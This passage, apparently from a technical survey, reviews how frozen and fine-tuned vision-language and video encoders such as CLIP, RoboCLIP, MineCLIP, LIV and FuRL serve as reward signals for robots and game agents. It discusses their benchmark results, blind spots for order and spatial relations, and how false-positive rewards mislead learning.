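| Winoground | 7.5 | 15.2 | 16.7 |
| What'sUp | 2.2 | 4.2 | 16.7 |
| MMVP (pairs from *Eyes Wide Shut?*) | 8.1 | 31.1 | 16.7 |

SigLIP 2 is better on all four, but it beats chance only on MMVP. The group score is strict because $2d$ must exceed both the difference between the pictures and the difference between the captions, so a low score could hide a small but consistent preference for the right picture. Such a preference might still be useful as a reward when the camera and arm are fixed.

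CLIP and SigLIP 2 show no sign of even a small preference for the correct caption when the choice is between left and right. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Readout Blindness*, took the left/right cases from ARO and balanced them so that the wording gave no clue to the answer. CLIP chose the correct caption 49.6% of the time and SigLIP 2 50.0%. Qwen3.6, a generative model that processes the image and the text together, reached 74.8%.

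Splitting captions and images into parts before comparing them also helps. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) does this with the same encoder, and raised SigLIP 2's group score by 13.7 points, to 21.6%, on Winoground captions that can be split sensibly. A slower method in *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) reached 66.0% on Winoground by using a graph of the objects and their relations over several turns.

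### Why training does not reward order, number or position

In a CLIP training batch of 32,768 captions, word order matters only if two captions have the same content in a different order. Suppose one pair does, and CLIP ignores order but otherwise matches images to captions perfectly. Each of the two images then has two equally good captions and a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69. Ignoring order therefore raises the average loss over the batch by about 0.00004.

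Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether several models need word order or image layout to match images with captions. They shuffled the words in every caption of two standard datasets and, in another version, cut each image into nine pieces and rearranged them. Most models did only slightly worse, so an encoder can do well at matching while treating a caption as an unordered "bag of words".

The training captions also contain few examples of spatial relations or large counts. In LAION-2B, a public dataset used to train open versions of CLIP, Kamath and colleagues found spatial prepositions such as "under" or "left of" in only 0.2% of captions. Exact numbers become rare as the number of objects grows. When the CountBench researchers filtered another LAION dataset for images whose object count matched the number in the caption, they found over 158,000 for "two" and about 100 for "ten". For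 more than six objects, people usually write a phrase such as "a group of".

If this explanation is right, training with captions that differ only in word order or number should help, and in some cases it does. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with reordered captions as wrong answers, and the resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 81% on ARO's relations, up from 63% for CLIP. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* used captions with the wrong number and raised CountBench accuracy from 31.67% to 75.93%.

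Spatial relations have been harder to fix. NegCLIP was correct on only 50.3% of the balanced left/right cases and 34.4% of What'sUp. When Kamath and colleagues added captions with the opposite preposition to the training batches, CLIP couldn't learn to tell them from the correct captions, even on the training data. It narrowed the options to the correct caption and its opposite, then gave both about the same probability. The lack of difficult wrong answers in training may therefore explain the failures with counts better than those with left and right.

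### Information that the score ignores

A low score on these benchmarks doesn't prove that the embeddings lack the information. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh tested this in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (2025), using computer-generated pictures of two coloured shapes or two coloured animals. When CLIP chose between a caption like "blue cylinder and red cube" and the same caption with the colours swapped, it was right 50 to 56% of the time.

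They then trained a simple linear classifier for each kind of object to predict that object's colour from a frozen embedding. On new combinations of objects and colours, the classifiers were right 95 to 99% of the time from image embeddings and 99 to 100% from text embeddings, so both kinds of embedding encoded which colour belonged to which object.

If an embedding recorded both colours without linking them to objects, a classifier could guess between the two and be right about 56% of the time on the shapes. This is a better baseline than the 12% expected from guessing among all eight colours. Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to behave this way, and classifiers reached 66% from their image embeddings and 85% from their text embeddings. The result for CLIP's images is therefore convincing, but the result for text is less so, because even the deliberately limited text encoder kept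 a lot of the information about which colour belonged to which object.

Two embeddings can both contain a relation that has no effect on their similarity. Suppose each embedding has three numbers, and the first records that there are two blocks. The image encoder uses the second number to record which block is on top, and the text encoder uses the third. If each encoder sets its unused number to zero, the similarity is the same whichever block is on top.

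| Input | Embedding | Dot product with "red on blue" | Dot product after swapping the sentence's last two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image of red on blue | (1, 0.3, 0) | 1 | 1.09 |
| Image of blue on red | (1, −0.3, 0) | 1 | 0.91 |
| Sentence "red on blue" | (1, 0, 0.3) | | |

CLIP seems to have a similar mismatch. The directions that the classifiers used to find colours in image and text embeddings had a cosine similarity of only 0.09 to 0.20. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore trained a matrix $A$ that changes the text embedding before the comparison:

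$$\text{score} = \phi(\text{image})\cdot A\,\phi(\text{text}).$$

They kept both encoders frozen and used captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on the shapes in the test set, and from 50% to 94% on the harder of the two animal datasets. A matrix trained on ordinary captioned photographs raised accuracy on ARO's relations from 63% to 82%, about as much as fine-tuning the whole encoder did. But it lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 56% to 46%. On the shapes, the modality gap grew slightly as accuracy rose, so closing the gap can't explain the improvement there.

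The matrix helped with position only when the training data covered it. Accuracy on What'sUp stayed at 31% after training on attributes, but training on half of the spatial photographs raised it to 54% on the other half.

Gideoni and colleagues argue that no linear map can align images and text completely. An exact linear map from one set of embeddings to the other exists only if every linear relation in the first set also holds in the second. They tested this with analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Text encoders ranked the right answer in their top ten more than 75% of the time, while vision encoders did so less than 45% of the time. This is consistent with the results of Koishigarina and colleagues, because matching the colours of two objects requires far less than complete alignment.

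Li, Du and colleagues recovered left and right from frozen encoders without any training. They matched the nouns in a caption to the patch features that resemble them. They then compared the average positions of the two objects:

$$D = \mathbf{e}\cdot(\mathbf{c}_{\text{subject}} - \mathbf{c}_{\text{object}}),$$

where $\mathbf{e}$ points in the direction that the caption names. Suppose the caption puts the mug to the right of the bowl, and the mug is 70% of the way across the image and the bowl 30%. Then $D$ is 0.4, and for the reversed caption it is −0.4. The method beat the answer probabilities of the generative models they tested, so the frozen features must contain directions that the usual score misses.

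$D$ was used to choose between captions, not as a reward. As a reward, it would usefully rise steadily as a robot moved the mug to the right, but it would keep rising after the mug had passed the bowl, so it would need a cap.

### Image goals and robot states

An image goal removes this mismatch. In the three-number example, the dot product with the goal image is 1.09 for an image of the correct stack and 0.91 for an image of the wrong one.

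But the relation may still have little effect on the distance, because a plain distance can't amplify a small number in the embedding as a trained classifier can. In the example, building the wrong stack adds $0.6^2 = 0.36$ to the squared distance. A different arm pose that changes some other number by 1 adds 1, so the robot again gains more by moving its arm. Koishigarina and colleagues' classifiers show that the embedding contains the information, but not that it has much influence on the distance to a goal image.

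No published test seems to compare how frozen encoders score a half-open drawer and a fully open one, or an object next to a container and one inside it, while the arm's pose stays the same. Results from robot footage mix these differences with others. In Roy and colleagues' test of SigLIP 2, for example, the frames could differ in the arm's pose as well as in the object's state. In Cui and colleagues' kitchen, CLIP often got the burner knobs wrong. That case is closer to a small change of state, but the goal photos came from other kitchens, so the scenes differed too.

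A direct test would need only a fixed camera and 25 photographs, showing a drawer open by five different amounts with the robot's arm in five poses for each. One could score each photograph against a sentence describing the goal and against a goal image. If the score changed more with the arm than with the drawer, a robot could raise the score without touching the drawer. Comparing the two kinds of goal would show whether the failure comes from matching images with text or from the image embeddings themselves.

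## Scoring whole videos against a sentence or a demonstration

A photograph of a half-open drawer fits both "opening the drawer" and "closing the drawer". A picture of the shut drawer can still specify closing, because the two actions end differently. For other goals, no single picture is enough. Luo, Zhang and colleagues found with their humanoid that no single pose amounts to running. Shaking a bottle and putting it back leaves the scene as it was. If a robot has to switch off a machine before cleaning it, the final scene may look the same even if it does the steps in the wrong order.

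Scoring such goals requires a video encoder, which turns a sequence of frames into one embedding. The score comes from comparing the embedding of the robot's video with that of a sentence or a demonstration video.

### RoboCLIP

Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*, used S3D, a video encoder with a matching text encoder. S3D had learned from HowTo100M, a collection of captioned clips of people doing everyday activities, with no robot manipulation in it. Sontakke and colleagues kept it frozen. They recorded 128 frames per episode and thinned them to the 32 that S3D accepts. The agent received nothing until the last step of the episode, when its reward was

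$$r_{\text{end}} = \phi(\text{episode})\cdot\phi(\text{goal}).$$

Here $\phi(\text{episode})$ is the embedding of the whole video and $\phi(\text{goal})$ is that of the sentence or demonstration. Unlike cosine similarity, this dot product also depends on the embeddings' norms, so a video whose embedding has a larger norm can score higher without matching the goal any better. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) tried the method again and found that the rewards for different successful videos of the same task differed by up to three orders of magnitude. It rescaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which doesn't change which video scores higher, except for creating ties at the two ends of the range.

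Sontakke and colleagues used three kinds of goal, with three simulated tasks for each:

| Goal | Simulator | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence, such as "robot closing green drawer" | Meta-World | Close drawer, close door, press button |
| A video of the same robot doing the task | Franka Kitchen | Move kettle, open hinged cabinet, open sliding cabinet |
| A video of a person or an animated hand | Meta-World | Press button, open drawer, open door |

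RoboCLIP's baselines, GAIL and AIRL, train a network to distinguish the agent's states from a demonstrator's, then reward the agent for states that the network classifies as the demonstrator's. Each baseline received one demonstration, as exact simulator states instead of pixels. Policies trained on RoboCLIP's reward did two to three times as well as the baselines, before any training on the true reward. In the kitchen, the RoboCLIP policies learned all three tasks, while the baselines mostly failed to touch the objects.

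This is a meaningful result for a method given only one video or sentence, but the comparison favours RoboCLIP. Sontakke and colleagues acknowledge that GAIL and AIRL normally need many demonstrations. They also picked the best RoboCLIP policy by its true reward, which nobody would have outside a simulator. Two of the three tasks specified by a sentence were closing a drawer and closing a door, the tasks on which Luo, He and colleagues had the most success with single-frame CLIP scores.

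Sontakke and colleagues also used CLIP to score the last frame of each episode against a sentence, and the resulting policies did very poorly. They suggest this is because CLIP lacks information about motion. But this test changed the encoder and its training data as well as the number of frames. Shuffling the 32 frames before passing them to S3D would test the role of motion more directly.

The kitchen robot's movements are better evidence that the score responds to motion. In the demonstration of the sliding cabinet, the arm swung in a wide arc. The trained robot copied the arc, missed the cabinet, and then adjusted to catch the handle. In the demonstration of the hinged cabinet, the wrist twirled. The trained robot twirled its wrist too, missed the handle, and got the door open by pushing near the hinge. Rewarding the style of a movement makes sense if the task is to wave, but here the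 score rewarded details irrelevant to opening a cabinet.

Researchers can also edit the goal by adding and subtracting embeddings. To reward closing a drawer, Sontakke and colleagues took the embedding of a video of a robot pressing a button, subtracted the text embedding of "red button", and added that of "green drawer". The resulting goal worked better than a sentence alone. Any offset that all text embeddings share cancels out, so the modality gap should do little harm.

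On harder tasks, such as opening a faucet, the robot sometimes approached the object without finishing the task. In these cases, further training on a single demonstration with recorded actions enabled it to finish.

### What a late reward costs

RoboCLIP gives a reward only once, at the end of each episode, so the agent can't collect extra reward by holding the drawer almost shut for as long as possible.

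The disadvantage is that the agent learns more slowly, because it gets one number for a whole episode and has to work out which actions raised it. If each of 128 actions shifts the final score by an independent random amount of about the same size, a single action explains only about 1/128 of the variation between episodes, so the agent needs many episodes to detect its effect. Discounting weakens the signal further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 127 steps away counts for 28% of its value.

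Sontakke and colleagues don't report a version that pays during the episode, so the actual cost is unknown.

### MineCLIP, trained on the game it scores

A year earlier, in *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) had computed a reward at every step by scoring only the agent's latest 16 frames. Their agents played Minecraft, a game of exploring, hunting and building. Their encoder, MineCLIP, was trained on video of the setting it would score, unlike S3D. They took 640,000 clips from YouTube videos of people playing the game, paired each with what the player was saying, and continued CLIP's contrastive training on these pairs. They updated only the last two layers of CLIP's networks and added new layers to combine the frames. MineCLIP was never trained on the agents' tasks, so its scores are zero-shot for the task but not for the game.

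One version of MineCLIP averages the embeddings of the 16 frames, which discards their order. The other passes them through two transformer layers that can use the order. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over four tasks per row. In the top two rows, the MineCLIP agents also received a reward for success.

| Tasks | MineCLIP with order | MineCLIP, averaged | Hand-written reward | Success reward only | Original CLIP |
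|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk, shear or hunt animals | 42 | 2 | 51 | <1 | 0 |
| Fight monsters | 32 | 33 | 38 | 14 | 0 |
| Find a place, dig a hole, lay carpet | 65 | 83 | n/a | n/a | 9 |

Frame order made a big difference only for the animals. A hole, a carpet or an ocean is visible in a single frame, so averaging over frames loses little. The results also varied a lot between training runs. For milking a cow, the order-sensitive version averaged 64.5%, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points.

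Fan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between MineCLIP and the hand-written rewards. But they compared only eight tasks, and the results varied so much that the test could easily miss a large difference. On one sheep task, agents succeeded 12% of the time with MineCLIP and 52% with the hand-written reward. On the other, they succeeded 8% and 42% of the time.

The bottom row uses MineCLIP itself to determine success. Its judgments had matched people's almost perfectly on 200 recorded attempts per task, but none of those attempts came from an agent searching for high MineCLIP scores, so the match may not hold for agents that do.

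The difference in results between MineCLIP and the success reward alone roughly shows how much a dense reward helps. It probably overstates how much RoboCLIP loses by not having one, because a success reward is zero for every failed attempt, while RoboCLIP's score can still rank the failures.

Agents did worse with a similarity reward from the original CLIP than with none. Those rewarded only for success beat the spider 48% of the time, while those guided by CLIP never beat it. Fan and colleagues suspect that Minecraft's creatures look so unlike real ones that CLIP's scores misled the agents.

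### An exploration bonus beats similarity

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found the same thing in three other games, even after training the encoders on them. Crafter is a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. Montezuma's Revenge is an old Atari game in which the player must collect keys and avoid deadly falls. In the Minigrid task, the agent walks through a grid of rooms and touches objects in a given order.

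Each game came with a written list of instructions. A program scored the agent's behaviour against the current instruction and moved to the next once the rewards for that instruction added up to 2.0. This lets errors accumulate. If unrelated behaviour has a similarity of 0.4 to an instruction at each step, the program marks that instruction complete after five steps.

Huang and colleagues tested two reward models: Pixl2R, which scores only the latest frame, and ELLM−, which scores a stretch of recent behaviour. Both used CLIP, because X-CLIP, an encoder trained on video, did no better. They fine-tuned the encoders on expert play paired with matching instructions, using 80,000 pairs for Minigrid and Crafter and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge. The failures they found are therefore not limited to zero-shot use.

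To test the fine-tuned encoders, they took matching pairs of behaviour and instruction and altered one side. The examples here are invented:

| Alteration | Behaviour | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the frames | Climbs up the ladder | "Climb down the ladder" |
| Negate the instruction | Climbs down the ladder | "Do not climb down the ladder" |
| Swap the order | Jumps the skull, then climbs down | "Climb down the ladder, then jump over the skull" |
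| Cut off part of the episode | Climbs down the ladder | "Climb down the ladder, then jump over the skull" |

All of these alterations left the similarity high, although fine-tuning had used similar altered pairs as wrong answers.

The negated and swapped pairs are clear failures, but the other results are weaker evidence. Pixl2R scores a single frame, so by design it can't detect order. A high score for a truncated episode may be reasonable if the score is meant to reward partial progress. In another variant, Huang and colleagues shortened the instruction instead of the episode, but an agent that climbs down and then jumps has still obeyed "climb down the ladder".

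Each agent's score below combines its success rates on the individual instructions. DEIR is an exploration bonus that rewards the agent for observations unlike its earlier ones, regardless of the instructions.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity (Pixl2R) | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
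| Similarity (ELLM−) | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| DEIR and Pixl2R | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| DEIR and ELLM− | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

Both similarity rewards did worse than no extra reward in every game, though the differences in Montezuma's Revenge were tiny. In Minigrid and Crafter, adding a similarity reward to the exploration bonus removed much of the bonus's benefit.

Crafter is a poor test of the encoder because the instructions were part of the problem. They gave the agent steps toward mining a diamond but didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacks.

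Still, an encoder that does well on recordings can make an agent perform worse. In Crafter, 98% of the pairs that Pixl2R's encoder accepted as matches in held-out recordings were correct, yet the agent scored little more than half as much as it did without Pixl2R. The recordings showed only expert play, which leaves out much of what a learning agent does. In Montezuma's Revenge, for instance, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs.

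### Why false positives do more harm

A false negative is a low score for behaviour that achieves the goal. Huang and colleagues suspected that false positives are worse, and tested this with simulated rewards computed from the agent's coordinates in Montezuma's Revenge. Using coordinates instead of an encoder let them add one kind of error at a time. The agent had to leave through a particular door. In every row it also received RND, another exploration bonus. The last column gives the area under the agent's reward curve, which measures how quickly and how much it learned.

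| Simulated reward | Reached the door (%) | Area under reward curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.55 |
| Correct, with instructions in order | 100 | 0.61 |
| Also pays a little near each target | 73.3 | 0.18 |
| Correct places, but in any order | 16.7 | 0.05 |

Having no simulated reward, which is like having only false negatives, barely slowed the agent. Rewarding it for following the instructions in any order hurt it badly. The agent kept pursuing the reward for the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without first fetching the key that opens the door. Carrying out all the instructions would have earned the most reward, but the agent rarely discovered this. Since the reward had no other fault, this is the clearest evidence of the harm caused by insensitivity to order.

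In another experiment, Huang and colleagues either removed a percentage of the correct rewards or added false rewards of 0.1 over the same percentage of the map. The false rewards hurt more, but the same percentage can produce different amounts of error. On a map with 1,000 locations and 10 correct rewards of 1, a 20% error rate would either remove rewards totaling 2 or add false rewards totaling 20.

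In the theoretical argument, the similarity reward is an estimate $h(s)$ of $V^*(s)$, the highest total discounted reward that an agent can still earn from state $s$. If the only true reward is 1 at the goal, a state $k$ steps away is worth about $\gamma^k$. A false negative makes $h$ too low, while a false positive makes it too high, because the agent still has to go back and do the step it skipped and so is farther from the goal than it seems.

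An earlier theorem limits how much an agent loses by learning from such estimates. The part of the loss that comes from $h$ is at most

$$(1-\beta)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{best}}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\Big]\right).$$

Here $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, with larger values giving the estimates less weight, and $\tilde V^*$ is the highest value achievable once $h$ is part of the reward. The first sum runs over the best policy's path and grows when estimates are too low, but it is bounded because $h$ is never negative. The second sum runs over the agent's own path and grows when estimates are too high. An agent seeks out states with high estimates, so each false positive can draw it toward more false positives.

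According to Huang and colleagues, the second sum does no harm if $h$ is "pessimistic", which means that no state's estimate exceeds the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, given the best action. They treat underestimates as meeting this condition, but some don't. Suppose $h$ is correctly 0.9 in one state and wrongly 0 in every state that can follow, with no reward in between. The condition fails even though no estimate is too high. The argument therefore applies to scores that are consistently low, but not to scores with scattered false negatives. The simulated rewards are better evidence that false positives do more harm than false negatives.

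### Paying less often

Huang and colleagues' remedy, BiMI (binary mutual information), replaces the running similarity reward with a single payment per instruction. They set a threshold $\hat q$ that about 90% of known correct pairs exceed. When the agent's behaviour passes it, the agent gets one reward and the program moves to the next instruction. With $l$ for the instruction, the reward is

$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[\text{score}\ge\hat q]-p(l),\,0\big),$$

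where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $p(l)$ is the share of steps in the previous round of training at which the instruction passed the threshold. If "climb the ladder" passed at 5% of steps, reaching the threshold pays 0.95. If it passed at 80% of steps, the match is probably spurious and pays only 0.20. Subtracting $p(l)$ is a simplified way of rewarding mutual information, a measure of how much the agent's behaviour reveals about which instruction it is following.

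BiMI improved Pixl2R by 67% and ELLM− by 22%. These are averages over three very different results:

| Change from adding BiMI | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixl2R | +14% | +199% | −15% |
| ELLM− | +4% | +74% | −12% |

Most of the gain came from Minigrid, where the original rewards had been especially bad. In Crafter, the threshold alone helped a little, but subtracting $p(l)$ more than cancelled that improvement. Crafter players have to eat and drink repeatedly to survive, and the formula treats this repetition as a sign of a false match.

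Even with BiMI, both similarity rewards did worse than the exploration bonus DEIR alone in all three games. In Minigrid, they scored 37.5 and 33.6, compared with 55.5 for DEIR. Combining BiMI with DEIR raised the score in Montezuma's Revenge from 0.174 with DEIR alone to 0.267 with Pixl2R and 0.279 with ELLM−. The combination made little difference in Minigrid (57.7 and 56.2) and scored well below DEIR alone in Crafter.

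### Do newer video encoders register order?

Bagad and Zisserman (2025), in *Chirality in Action*, tested encoders on pairs of opposite actions, such as folding and unfolding, in ordinary videos. For each pair, they trained a linear classifier on frozen embeddings to tell the two actions apart. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are the accuracies in percent on clips from Something-Something V2:

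| Encoder | Averaged over time | Kept in order |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53.5 | 71.6 |
| InternVideo2.5 | 55.8 | 80.0 |
| VideoMAE | 80.3 | 85.7 |
| V-JEPA | 80.4 | 85.4 |

CLIP embeds each frame separately, so a video and its reversal have the same average embedding. VideoMAE and V-JEPA lose less from averaging because their networks mix information between frames first. DINOv2, which was trained only on still images, reached 79.7% when its frame embeddings were kept in order, about the same as the much larger video model InternVideo2.5. This suggests that a sequence of image embeddings can contain most of the information a classifier needs.

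Goal scoring doesn't use a classifier, and results are much worse without one. In *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval* (Bagad and Zisserman, 2025), models had to use a sentence such as "opening a door" to rank clips of that action above clips of its opposite. Random ranking gives an average precision of 50. On the Something-Something clips, CLIP scored 52.0, Perception Encoder 50.1 and InternVideo2 52.5. *RESUME* (2026) found a similar split. Temporal order could be read from frozen frame features without training, but comparisons between video and text barely reflected it.

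Embeddings taken from generative models do better. These models normally write text about a video, but their internal activations can also serve as an embedding. Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which its developers trained for search, scored 72.0. Bagad and Zisserman raised the score of another model, Tarsier 2, from 77.7 to 88.9 by fine-tuning it without video, on 20,000 sets of three sentences. In many sets, the wrong match described an opposite action.

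The embeddings of a video and its reversal still differ surprisingly little. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh, 2026) compared 990 clips with their reversed copies in Qwen3-VL-Embedding and found an average cosine similarity of 0.951. On average, the two clip embeddings were 0.29 apart and the embeddings of their matching sentences were 0.67 apart. The difference between the clips was nearly at right angles to the difference between the sentences, with an average cosine of 0.089. Multiplying the last three averages gives about 0.017, which is roughly the forward sentence's margin for the forward clip plus the reversed sentence's margin for the reversed clip. Each sentence therefore scores its own clip only about 0.009 higher on average. A change in lighting or camera angle could easily raise a robot's score by more than that.

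Given a sentence, the model chose correctly between a clip and its reversal 62.8% of the time. Some information about order seems to disappear inside the network. Oyama and colleagues found that it was strongest in or just after the middle layers and faded toward the output. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar loss in Qwen2.5-VL. A classifier distinguished forward from reversed video 73.1% of the time using the vision encoder's output, but only 51 to 53% of the time using late layers of the language model. Standard tests can miss this problem, since generative video models in *What Happens When* (2025) kept over 82% of their accuracy on nine benchmarks when the frames were shuffled.

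Oyama and colleagues raised accuracy at choosing between forward and reversed clips to 72.0% by training the middle layers to push each clip away from its reversal. An added loss kept the embeddings close to the original ones, so ordinary video search got no worse. But on one set of household videos, the model became worse at distinguishing actions with the same verb and different objects. If the sentence asked for a drawer to be closed, a robot scored this way might get more credit for closing it than for opening it, but a smaller penalty than before for closing a door instead.

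## Fine-tuning the encoder on a little data from the task

A frozen encoder's training data may not include the robot, camera angle or simulator used in the task. Fine-tuning the encoder on a small set of images or videos from that setting may make the score work better there, but the score is then no longer zero-shot for that setting and may get worse elsewhere. Some methods also need recordings of the robot succeeding at the task, which is a drawback if the score is meant to train the robot to do it.

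### Captions that describe positions

Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, wanted to use CLIP to reward a simulated robot arm for arranging blocks and pucks. For the goal "yellow object close to a blue object", CLIP's score rose as the objects approached each other but dropped in the picture where they were closest. CLIP could identify the objects but not their arrangement, so the researchers used its ability to identify objects to create training data for recognizing arrangements.

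They collected pictures with the arm and objects in random positions. For each object, they computed a heat map of the parts of the picture that most affected CLIP's match with a phrase such as "red block", and took the hottest pixel as the object's location. They then used simple rules to turn the locations into captions, for example that the red block was farther right than the yellow one. They trained CLIP on these picture-caption pairs with its usual contrastive loss. They don't report how many pictures they used.

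The robot got a reward of 1 when the goal sentence matched the camera image better than the alternative sentences did, and 0 otherwise. It learned to push two pucks together, stack two blocks and place one block to the right of another. It did as well as it did with a reward computed from the objects' true positions, but failed on all three tasks when the reward came from the original CLIP's score. The method needs no demonstrations or human labels, although the user has to name the objects in advance.

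Training the network from scratch on the same data also worked well, so the new reward may depend little on CLIP's general knowledge. It's therefore unclear whether the reward would work for objects missing from the generated captions. Mahmoudieh and colleagues tested a policy already trained with the rewards on a new colour of block, but they didn't test the reward itself on it.

*CLIP-Motion* (Dang and Edelkamp, 2023) similarly fine-tuned CLIP to match goal descriptions for six tasks in the Meta-World simulator. Agents learned less well from the resulting reward than from the paper's own method, which fine-tunes CLIP to recognise the movement between two frames, such as reaching for a drawer handle. But that method used 100,000 labelled samples per task, including failed attempts, and its labelling rules rely on the simulator's internal state. Anyone with access to that state could compute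 the reward directly, and agents in the study learned even better that way.

### The order of events, with a sentence as the goal

VIP had no text encoder. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) extended it to sentences by adding CLIP's loss to VIP's. VIP's loss makes a frame's distance to the video's last frame reflect the number of steps left. CLIP's loss pulls that last frame toward the sentence describing the video. Together, the two losses should make the earlier frames approach the sentence too.

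The two losses are closely related. VIP's loss also works with a sentence as the goal, if $d_t$ is the distance from frame $t$ to the sentence. Suppose each video is just its last frame repeated. Then $d_t$ and $d_{t+1}$ are the same number, $d$, and the loss becomes

$$(1-\gamma)d+\log\big(\text{mean of }e^{1-(1-\gamma)d'}\big) = -\log\frac{e^{-(1-\gamma)d}}{\text{mean of }e^{-(1-\gamma)d'}}+1,$$

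where $d'$ is the distance from the sentence to each of the last frames in the batch. Apart from the added 1, this is the contrastive loss for matching one sentence with many images. In other words, CLIP's loss is what remains of VIP's when nothing happens in the videos. Ma and colleagues take this as a reason to give the two parts equal weight, and found that equal weights worked well in every setting they tried.

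LIV is CLIP trained further on 90,000 captioned clips of people working in kitchens. It was then fine-tuned with the same loss on robot data. For the kitchen simulator, the data were 250 demonstrations of five tasks. For a tabletop scene in Meta-World, they were 50,000 short episodes of random movement, labeled with whatever the robot happened to achieve. A planner then used the score, with goals given as sentences.

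| Encoder | Success in kitchen (%) | Success on tabletop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0 | 18.2 |
| CLIP fine-tuned with CLIP's loss | 3.2 | 30.7 |
| CLIP fine-tuned with LIV's loss | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| LIV | 1.3 | 29.7 |
| LIV fine-tuned with LIV's loss | 20.0 | 55.2 |

In the kitchen, training on 90,000 clips of people raised CLIP's success rate by about one point, while training on 250 robot demonstrations raised it by 15. The fine-tuned score also depended on the instruction. When the planner received random sentences instead of the correct instructions, success with fine-tuned LIV fell from 20% to 0. With R3M, which was not fine-tuned, success rose from 8.8% to 12.1%, apparently because R3M's score rewards almost any visible change.

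These success rates are modest even though the conditions were favourable. The kitchen demonstrations covered the same five tasks as the test, and the planner started with a fixed movement that brought the arm close to the right object.

### Overfitting to the demonstrations

Ma and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned encoders as input for behaviour cloning, which doesn't use the goal score. In the kitchen, policies using the original CLIP succeeded 22% of the time. Fine-tuning with the full LIV loss raised this to 26.8%, but using only CLIP's loss lowered it to 14.0%, and using only VIP's to 14.8%. Ma and colleagues attribute the declines to overfitting on the small dataset. With the full loss, even 10 demonstrations per task helped, raising success from 7.3% to 22.0%. They don't report planning results with so few demonstrations, so this is little evidence about the score.

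Fine-tuning with CLIP's loss alone harmed these policies but slightly improved planning. That loss trains only on the last frame of each video, and the scores of earlier frames in the demonstrations became uneven. An agent that receives the score at every step would encounter these uneven scores, but the planner did not, because it scored only the last frame of each plan.

Training an encoder from scratch can be even worse. One trained with VIP's loss on a task's 20 demonstrations was unusable.

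### Small added layers that learn during practice

*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the image and text encoders frozen and adds a small two-layer network on top of each. The score is the cosine similarity between the two networks' outputs. The training data come from the robot's own attempts at the task, so nobody has to record demonstrations, but training requires a signal that shows when the robot has succeeded.

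The networks learn by comparing pairs of frames. With $s$ for the score and $\delta$ for a required margin, the loss for a pair is

$$\max\big(0,\ s_{\text{worse}}-s_{\text{better}}+\delta\big).$$

If the better frame scores 0.30, the worse one 0.27, and the margin is 0.10, the loss is 0.07, because the scores differ by only 0.03. A frame from a successful attempt counts as better than one from a failed attempt, though this rule is crude because the two attempts can begin with identical frames. Within a successful attempt, later frames count as better than earlier ones. Before the first success, the frame closer to a goal image in the frozen encoder's embedding space counts as better.

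A misleading score can prevent the first success from ever happening. When Fu and colleagues trained a robot to open a door with an unadapted score, the gripper went to where it should end up after opening the door and never touched the handle. They therefore had a second agent, rewarded only for success, take turns controlling the robot until it had collected enough successful frames. These are the average success rates over ten Meta-World tasks, with five training runs per task:

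| Reward and training | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| CLIP score alone | 0 |
| Success reward alone | 37 |
| Success reward and frozen LIV score | 28 |
| The same, with a second agent taking turns | 54 |
| FuRL without a goal image | 70 |
| FuRL | 76 |

Adding the frozen LIV score made the robot perform worse than using no score. FuRL improved on that result by 48 points, 26 from taking turns and 22 from the trained layers. When the target's position changed between attempts, the trained layers raised the result only from 57 to 65%. No method learned to pick up and place an object or to insert a peg, so FuRL had few or no successful attempts to learn from on those tasks.

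Klissarov and colleagues noted in 2025 that it was unclear which encoders are easiest to fine-tune. The choice made little difference in FuRL, where the same method reached 70% with CLIP instead of LIV. Both versions trained new layers for each task, so neither result shows whether the improved score would work on another task.

### Separating the scene from the camera angle

In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated why CLIP without fine-tuning makes a poor reward in Meta-World. During a perfect attempt at pressing a button, the score fluctuated and often fell as the robot approached the goal. When they compared pictures of five tasks with the five instructions, the correct matches scored barely higher than the incorrect ones. In a plot of the embeddings, pictures from the same camera angle grouped together even if they showed different tasks. These tests used ViT-B/32, a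 small CLIP model, so larger ones may have these problems to a lesser degree.

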